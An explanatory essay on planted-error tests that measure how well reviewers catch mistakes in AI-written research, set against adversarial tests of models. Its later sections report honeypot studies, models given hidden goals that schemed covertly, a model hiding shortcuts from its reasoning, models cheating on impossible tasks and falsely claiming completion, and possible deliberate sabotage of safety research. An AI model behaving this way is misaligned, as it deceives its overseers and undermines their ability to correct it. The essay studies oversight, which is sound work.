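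Testers should write the scoring rules before they see any reviews. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases in which examiners at the Houston laboratory judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer. The success rate is 100% if those answers count as acceptable and about 60% if they count as misses. Some of the evidence was poor, so "inconclusive" may often have been the right answer, but a laboratory that chose its rule after seeing the results could choose the more flattering one.

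In a review, a remark such as "the references need checking" is the equivalent of "inconclusive". Nguyen and colleagues' rule requires a review to identify the altered passage and explain the problem, so it would exclude such remarks. The tester can count them separately. Two people who don't know which version the reviewer received should apply the rule independently.

### The sealed register and the removal of errors

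The tester needs a register of every planted error, listing the document and version, the original wording, the altered wording and the date. Reviewers and their managers should not have access to it during the test. In Houston, the quality division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management, so the people being tested do not control the answers.

A few others have to know about individual errors. When the Houston laboratory uses a police officer's name on an invented case, it tells the officer, because an analyst might call and the officer would give the test away by not recognising the case. Similarly, a reviewer might ask an author for a copy of a paper that does not exist, so the author has to know what to answer.

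Every planted error must be removed before anyone outside the test can rely on the text. It is safest to apply the reviewers' genuine corrections to the untouched original, because someone who repairs the altered copy by hand may overlook a changed number in the abstract. A second person should check the final version against the register and close each entry, and the organisation should release nothing until every entry is closed. If a reviewer recommended rejection because of a planted error, the editor has to reconsider the paper without that objection.

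Testers also need to control where copies of the planted material end up. The Houston laboratory limits its fingerprint tests to burglaries and other non-violent crimes because its examiners search only a local database in those cases, which keeps the test prints out of the state and national databases. A journal should likewise keep altered texts out of preprint servers and citation indexes, from which other authors and AI models could copy a fabricated reference.

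### General consent

Before the programme begins, the reviewers should agree that some of the texts they receive over, say, the next year will contain planted errors, without learning which texts or which kinds of error. The airport and the Houston laboratory work this way, and it avoids the deception in stings such as Bohannon's. Chen and Howe told their participants about the added targets because a clinic would not be able to deceive its radiologists. Reviewers in the Vienna conference experiment were even told how many of their abstracts ChatGPT had written.

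Asking reviewers for consent may raise the detection rate, because people who expect a test take more care. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which forensic laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. This effect should be smaller in a long programme with rare errors than in a single afternoon's experiment, because few people can treat every text as a test for a year.

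If the text has human authors, they have to consent as well, because a planted error could damage their reputation if the altered text became public. Reviewers should also know beforehand who will see their individual scores. Using texts that need reviewing anyway is fairer, because the reviewers' work is then useful even when they find no planted errors.

### What a fabricated reference measures

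A fabricated reference is a realistic error and the easiest to plant. The tester can write one in minutes, and a thorough database search leaves little doubt about whether the work exists.

But a reviewer who catches one has shown only that somebody looked it up, or recognised that it was wrong. The reviewer may have no idea whether the experiment makes sense. Software can do the same job. Other planted errors require different work:

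| Planted error | How a reviewer can find it | What a catch shows | Could software find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Search for the title | Someone checked that the source exists | Yes, with some false alarms |
| Wrong number | Compare it with a table, or recalculate it from the data | Someone checked the arithmetic or the data | Often, if it has the data |
| Claim that its source does not support | Open the source and read the relevant part | Someone understood both texts | Sometimes, if it can obtain the source |
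| Missing control | Ask what else could explain the result | Someone judged the design of the experiment | Sometimes, but experts may disagree with its verdict |

The errors lower in the table are better tests of scientific judgement, but they are harder to plant well. To turn a supported claim into an unsupported one, the tester has to read the source closely and make sure that no other cited work supports the new wording. Removing a control means changing the methods, the results and often a figure. Specialists may then disagree about whether the control was necessary, though they rarely disagree about whether a fabricated reference is an error.

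Fabricated references are therefore best used to check whether anyone examined the reference list at all. Reviewers who miss most of them probably aren't checking whether sources support the claims either, unless they spend their time on the few sources that matter most. If reviewers catch nearly all the fabricated references, the tester still knows very little about how they would handle a missing control.

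### A worked example

Suppose a company's reviewers check 800 short AI-written reports with ten references each. In 40 of the reports, a tester has replaced one genuine reference with a fabricated one. The reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted references. They also catch 13 fabricated references that the tester did not plant, and wrongly flag 5% of the genuine references.

The detection rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. To narrow it to ten percentage points either side, the tester would need about 90 planted references (1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.1²).

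This calculation treats the 40 results as independent, but a careless reviewer is likely to miss several. Suppose each of ten reviewers received four of the planted references, and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is 0.2. The 40 results then provide as much information as 40 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 25 independent results, and the interval widens to about 45% to 81%.

The test is also much too small to rank the reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 false images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. Where a low score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as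 long:

new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a reliability of *r* = 0.7 for 100 images, ten images (*k* = 0.1) would give a reliability of only 0.19. If reviewers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, testing each one with four planted references would give almost no information about who is better.

### Estimating the errors that remain

Software engineers call the next step *error seeding*. If reviewers catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, the total number of natural errors is the number caught divided by the detection rate. Here that is 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20, so seven unplanted fabricated references remain in the reports.

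An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* works in the same way. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults in a program and 219 of its original faults, which suggests the program had 219 ÷ 0.73 = 300 original faults. That leaves 81 original faults in the program, along with the 27 planted faults that nobody found. If the tester had kept no register, 14 planted references would remain in the reviewers' reports.

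Chance affects both the 26 and the 13, so the estimate of 20 is uncertain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for this method. A rough calculation gives between 14 and 30 natural fabricated references in all, so the reviewers could have missed anywhere from one to 17.

The larger uncertainty is whether natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. The 13 natural references that the reviewers caught imply very different totals depending on the answer:

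| Ease of catching natural references, compared with planted ones | Detection rate for natural references | Estimated total | Estimated number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as easy | 32.5% | 40 | 27 |
| Three quarters as easy | 49% | 27 | 14 |
| Equally easy | 65% | 20 | 7 |
| A quarter easier | 81% | 16 | 3 |

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind the method. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard each error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed. The planted errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, but they were not all equally hard, and the same was true of the programs' original errors. A tester can therefore plant errors as hard to find as natural ones, but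 can't assume that any particular set matches them.

For fabricated references, the tester can check the assumption directly. After the review, software and an assistant could check all 8,000 references and count the natural fabrications. If they found 22, the reviewers would have caught 13 of 22, or 59%, which is close to the 65% for planted ones. Nobody can make such a count for missing controls, so the estimate of how many remain is much less trustworthy. A good match for references doesn't show how well the planted missing controls resemble the natural ones.

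The number of errors can also be estimated without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same reports independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 natural errors, another finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, and so has probably found half of all the errors. The estimated total is therefore 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The estimate will be too low if some errors are much easier to find than others.

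### The sensitivity index

The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate to measure how well the reviewers can tell fabricated references from genuine ones:

*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the example, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.0.

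*d′* is based on a model in which every reference strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. The genuine references form one bell curve along this scale, and the fabricated ones form another with the same spread, closer to the suspicious end. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks. At zero the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. At 2.0 the curves still overlap, so the reviewer will make mistakes whatever level of suspicion they choose as the threshold for flagging a reference.

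That level is called the *criterion*. Reviewers with a *d′* of 2.0 could catch 38% of fabricated references with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 65% with 5%, or 88% with 20%. They are equally good at telling fabricated references from real ones, but differ in how readily they object. In the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed, making targets rarer mainly changed the criterion.

The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 by the same formula. They were judging teaching videos, so the comparison only illustrates how to interpret *d′*. The measure works best when people give a verdict on every item. A reviewer who never looks at the reference list gets a low *d′*, even if they could easily have recognised the fabrications in it.

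Even with a *d′* of 2.0, the false alarms would be a burden. The 800 reports contain about 7,940 genuine references, and the reviewers wrongly flag 5% of them, or 397. That is about ten for every fabricated reference they catch. If half of the references in the test were fabricated, a much larger share of the same reviewers' flags would be correct, because there would be far fewer genuine references to flag. Testers should report how many flags were correct (here 39 of 436, or 9%) alongside *d′*.

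### How the test goes wrong

Reviewers can sometimes tell that an error was planted. The Houston analysts recognised 51 of 861 test cases, or 6%, excluding 40 firearms checks that the examiners knew about. They noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. The quality staff responded by writing more messily or with the other hand. A fabricated reference could be just as easy to recognise, for instance if it were the only one in the list without page numbers.

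The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a test and can explain how they recognised it, and charges $1 for a wrong guess. The explanations help the quality division see what to fix, but the scheme has also made analysts look out for tests. Reviewers could report suspected plants in the same way, and the tester should score those cases separately, because recognising a test is different from finding an error.

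Reviewers can also learn to recognize planted errors. At the European airport, the average share of false images that screeners detected rose over the four years to around 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. As the scores bunched together near the top, the number of images needed to tell screeners apart with a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Testers of AI-written research will also need a supply of new errors, and should publish errors only after they stop using them.

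Buser and colleagues also warn that when the software indicates that a suspicious item was not planted, screeners may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Reviewers could make a similar mistake if they came to think of errors as planted by testers. The tester should remind them that the register lists only planted errors and that the model has probably added some of its own.

The score can also become a target. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results. If a publisher did the same with fabricated references, its reviewers would sensibly run every reference list through a checking program and spend less time on the methods. Their detection rate might rise from 65% to 95% while they missed more of the errors that only a scientist could find. To notice this, the publisher would have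 to keep planting other kinds of error, including some that do not count towards anyone's reward.

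## How the test differs from an adversarial test of a model

A planted-error test measures how well reviewers check a model's work. In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the model behave badly to learn what it will do. Both tests use a trap, sometimes in the same kind of research task, so their results are easy to confuse.

| | Planted-error test | Adversarial test of a model |
|---|---|---|
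| What is under test | The reviewer | The model |
| Who chooses the errors | The tester, who records them before the review | The model, in situations that the tester sets up |
| Whether the source of the errors adapts to the reviewer | No, the tester fixes them in advance | Often there is no reviewer, but the tester adapts to the model by trying new situations |
| Result | An average over the planted errors | Usually the worst behaviour found |
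| What counts as a pass | A detection rate above a level chosen beforehand, with few false alarms | No serious misbehaviour, or less than a set limit |
| What a pass permits one to conclude | Reviewers would catch about the same share of similar errors | The model probably won't misbehave in similar situations |

Reviewers can pass a planted-error test and still miss many errors. If a journal required a detection rate of 60%, reviewers who caught 26 of 40 fabricated references would pass. In an adversarial test of a model, one act of sabotage in 300 attempts could be the main finding, because it may do lasting damage.

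Having an AI model as the reviewer does not make a planted-error test adversarial. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models acted as reviewers and compared pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws. The test did not measure whether the same models introduce such flaws when they design experiments.

### What the Gemini 4 Argon tests measured

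*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports tests that Google built to tempt its model to sabotage safety monitoring, the checks for harmful behaviour by AI systems. Gemini 4 Argon did not do so in these tests, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The result is evidence about how the model behaves when it has an opportunity to weaken oversight, but not about whether a person would notice sabotage. The model committed none, so there was nothing to find and no detection rate to calculate. Even if it had committed sabotage, the people who built the test would have known what to look for, unlike someone reviewing the model's ordinary work.

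A clean result is more reassuring when it comes from more attempts. If a model commits no sabotage in 300 independent attempts, the formula used earlier for reviewers who all miss an error gives a 95% interval of 0 to 1.2% (1 − 0.025^(1/300)) for the true rate of sabotage. That interval applies only to situations like the ones tested. A tester who has tried hard to provoke sabotage can argue that ordinary work is less likely to trigger it, but cannot rule out a trigger that nobody thought of.

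The model may also recognise the test. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed *honeypots* in code that companies actually use. A honeypot is a realistic opportunity for a model to pursue a goal that its developers do not share. Models that recognised a honeypot as a test usually behaved better, although some still took the opportunity. Reviewers who expect planted errors also tend to take more care, so both kinds of test can give results that are too favourable.

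The researchers gave some models hidden goals to check that their honeypots could catch a model that had one. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming, meaning that the models covertly acted on a goal that conflicted with their developers' goals. This shows that the honeypots can work, but not that models have such goals when nobody supplies them.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. Trying an evaluation on deliberately misaligned models is close to a planted-error test, with a bad model in place of a bad reference and the evaluation in place of the reviewer. If the evaluation cannot recognise a model known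 to be bad, a pass for an unknown model provides little reassurance.

Developers can also test whether a model is *able* to deceive them. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether models can work out facts about their own deployment and reason about how to get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tasks very likely could not scheme successfully. This conclusion would be stronger than one drawn from good behaviour, because it would not depend on the model's goals. But it would hold only until a more capable model passes the tasks, and it assumes that the model did not fail on purpose.

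### Average against worst case

Suppose a tester plants 80 errors in AI-written reports, 20 each of four types, and reviewers catch 58 of them:

| Planted error | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Misread figure | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Claim that its source does not support | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Missing control | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| All | 58 of 80 | 72.5% |

The average of 72.5% assumes equal numbers of each type. Other mixes of accidental errors change it only moderately unless one type dominates:

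| Wrong numbers / misread figures / unsupported claims / missing controls | Overall detection rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 30% / 20% / 10% | 84% | 160 |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 72.5% | 275 |
| 10% / 20% / 30% / 40% | 61% | 390 |
| 0% / 0% / 0% / 100% | 20% | 800 |

A source whose only errors were missing controls would get 80% of them past the reviewers, even if the reviewers were as careful as before. No one could predict this from the average of 72.5%.

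The overall detection rate is the sum of *w* × *p* over all types of error, where *w* is a type's share of the errors and *p* is the rate at which reviewers catch it. For accidental errors, the shares depend on how the model works and what it is writing about. There is no particular reason for them to be largest where *p* is smallest, so an average over a realistic mix is a reasonable guide. A deceptive author who knows which errors reviewers miss can use mostly those, and the detection rate then falls towards the lowest *p*. A planted-error score is therefore a better guide to how often reviewers catch accidental errors than to how often they catch deliberate deception.

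Reporting the lowest rate alongside the average would help, but not enough, because a deceptive author could use a type of error that isn't among the tester's four, and reviewers might catch none of those. The lowest rate is also less certain because it is based on fewer errors. The 95% Wilson interval is about 62% to 81% for 58 errors caught out of 80, and 8% to 42% for 4 out of 20.

Real results can be just as uneven. GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, but few of the citation errors. Combining reviewers raises the average detection rate, but the group may still miss the same kind of error. Litvak's tests included several omissions that no system caught.

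### Errors that survive training

An author can produce errors suited to the reviewers' weaknesses without intending to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen in AI safety research. Developers train models partly on human approval. If people reject work with errors they notice, training discourages those errors. It does not discourage errors that people overlook, and may even reward them if they make the work look more convincing. The remaining errors are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least able to catch.

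The four error types illustrate how this could affect a planted-error score. Suppose a model's reports originally contain 100 errors of each type, and training then removes each type in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. That leaves 5 wrong numbers, 10 misread figures, 15 unsupported claims and 80 missing controls, for a total of 110 errors instead of 400. The same reviewers would catch about 42 of them, a detection rate of 39%.

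Training has still helped, because about 68 errors get past the reviewers instead of 110. But anyone who relied on the old score would divide the 42 errors caught by 0.725, get a total of about 58, and conclude that only 16 remain, when the true number is about four times as high. A tester should therefore repeat the planted-error test after each major change to the model, basing the planted errors on thorough checks of its new output. Errors that ordinary reviewers happened to catch would be a poor basis, because training removes those.

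Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strong this effect is in research papers. Google has seen something similar in a model's written reasoning. According to Dragan and Popa, the company accidentally exposed that reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts during one training run. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have greatly overstated the model's improvement.

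Models may also make accidental errors that no human author would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name. A tester who drew planted errors only from human-written papers would leave such mistakes out, so even for accidental errors, the score depends on which errors the tester includes.

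### When the author is trying to pass review

In the mixed case, the text's author tries to get errors past the reviewers, and the tester measures how many they catch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that AI companies run such controlled experiments and report the share of attempts caught, overall and by type of task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version for collections of research papers, with AI-assisted reviewers.

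Advocates of adversarial tests can argue that nothing else measures oversight of an untrustworthy model. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among the tasks of human oversight. They also say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The tester controls how detectable the errors are in an ordinary planted-error test, but with an untrustworthy model this depends on the model. A high score on errors that nobody tried to hide could therefore be quite misleading about how well reviewers detect deliberately hidden ones.

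The usual reply is that most errors in AI-written science today are accidental. Models can fabricate a reference, misread a figure or overstate a conclusion without intent to deceive. A journal that prepared mainly for deception might neglect the mistakes readers actually encounter.

This reply is probably right about most papers, but nobody has measured what share of the errors are accidental. Some conduct is also hard to classify as accidental or deceptive, such as the repeated training runs that inflated the results in Epoch AI's experiment. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks give a model unusually strong reasons to cheat, so these figures can't be applied to scientific papers, but they make it unsafe to assume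 that every false statement in a model's report is an honest mistake.

The rarity of deliberate errors also matters less if they do more harm than accidental ones. An accidental error in a safety evaluation could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, but a model trying to get a dangerous successor released would introduce only errors that make the successor look safer.

On the other hand, catching a deceptive author once may be enough. If reviewers have an independent 20% chance of catching each error, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.8^10). The company could then investigate everything else the model had written. But this works only if the reviewers report the error and somebody recognises that it was deliberate. The chance of catching any error is also lower if all ten exploit the same gap in the reviewers' knowledge, because reviewers who miss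 one are then more likely to miss the others.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a mixed test does not show whether a model would try to subvert research without being told to, and that the safe, enclosed setting the test requires makes it less realistic. The result also depends on how capable the model is. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors from one model, they might still miss most of the errors from a more capable one. The measured rate is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst case, and testers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

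### When to use both

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* distinguishes tests for misaligned behaviour, which indicate how much oversight a model needs, from experiments on reviewers, which indicate how much bad work the oversight could catch. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

For a journal whose authors use chatbots to help write their papers, a planted-error test is more useful than an adversarial test because it measures how many ordinary mistakes the journal's reviewers miss. The journal does not control which models its authors use and could not test them all. A company deciding whether a model may act without human review needs an adversarial test instead, because no reviewer will check what the model does.

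Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Even if those people caught every problem they saw, their detection rate would be weak evidence about the rest. A test of the whole process would have to plant errors before the automated monitors run, so that it also counted those that never reached a person.

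A company needs both tests if it relies on people to check research written by a model it does not fully trust. Suppose the model writes 10,000 reports, and 2% of them each contain one serious accidental error. If reviewers catch 72.5% of these errors, 55 of the 200 get through. Suppose also that the model committed no sabotage in 300 adversarial tests. The true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 reports. If the model chose the type of error that reviewers catch only 20% of the time, up to 96 sabotaged reports would get through.

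This upper estimate depends on the results of both tests, and the true number of sabotaged reports may well be zero. The company could lower the estimate from 96 to about 10 with 3,000 clean adversarial tests instead of 300, or to 48 if reviewers learned to catch 60% of the errors they now mostly miss. The extra adversarial tests would be much less useful if the model recognised them as tests. Better reviewers would also catch more of the accidental errors.
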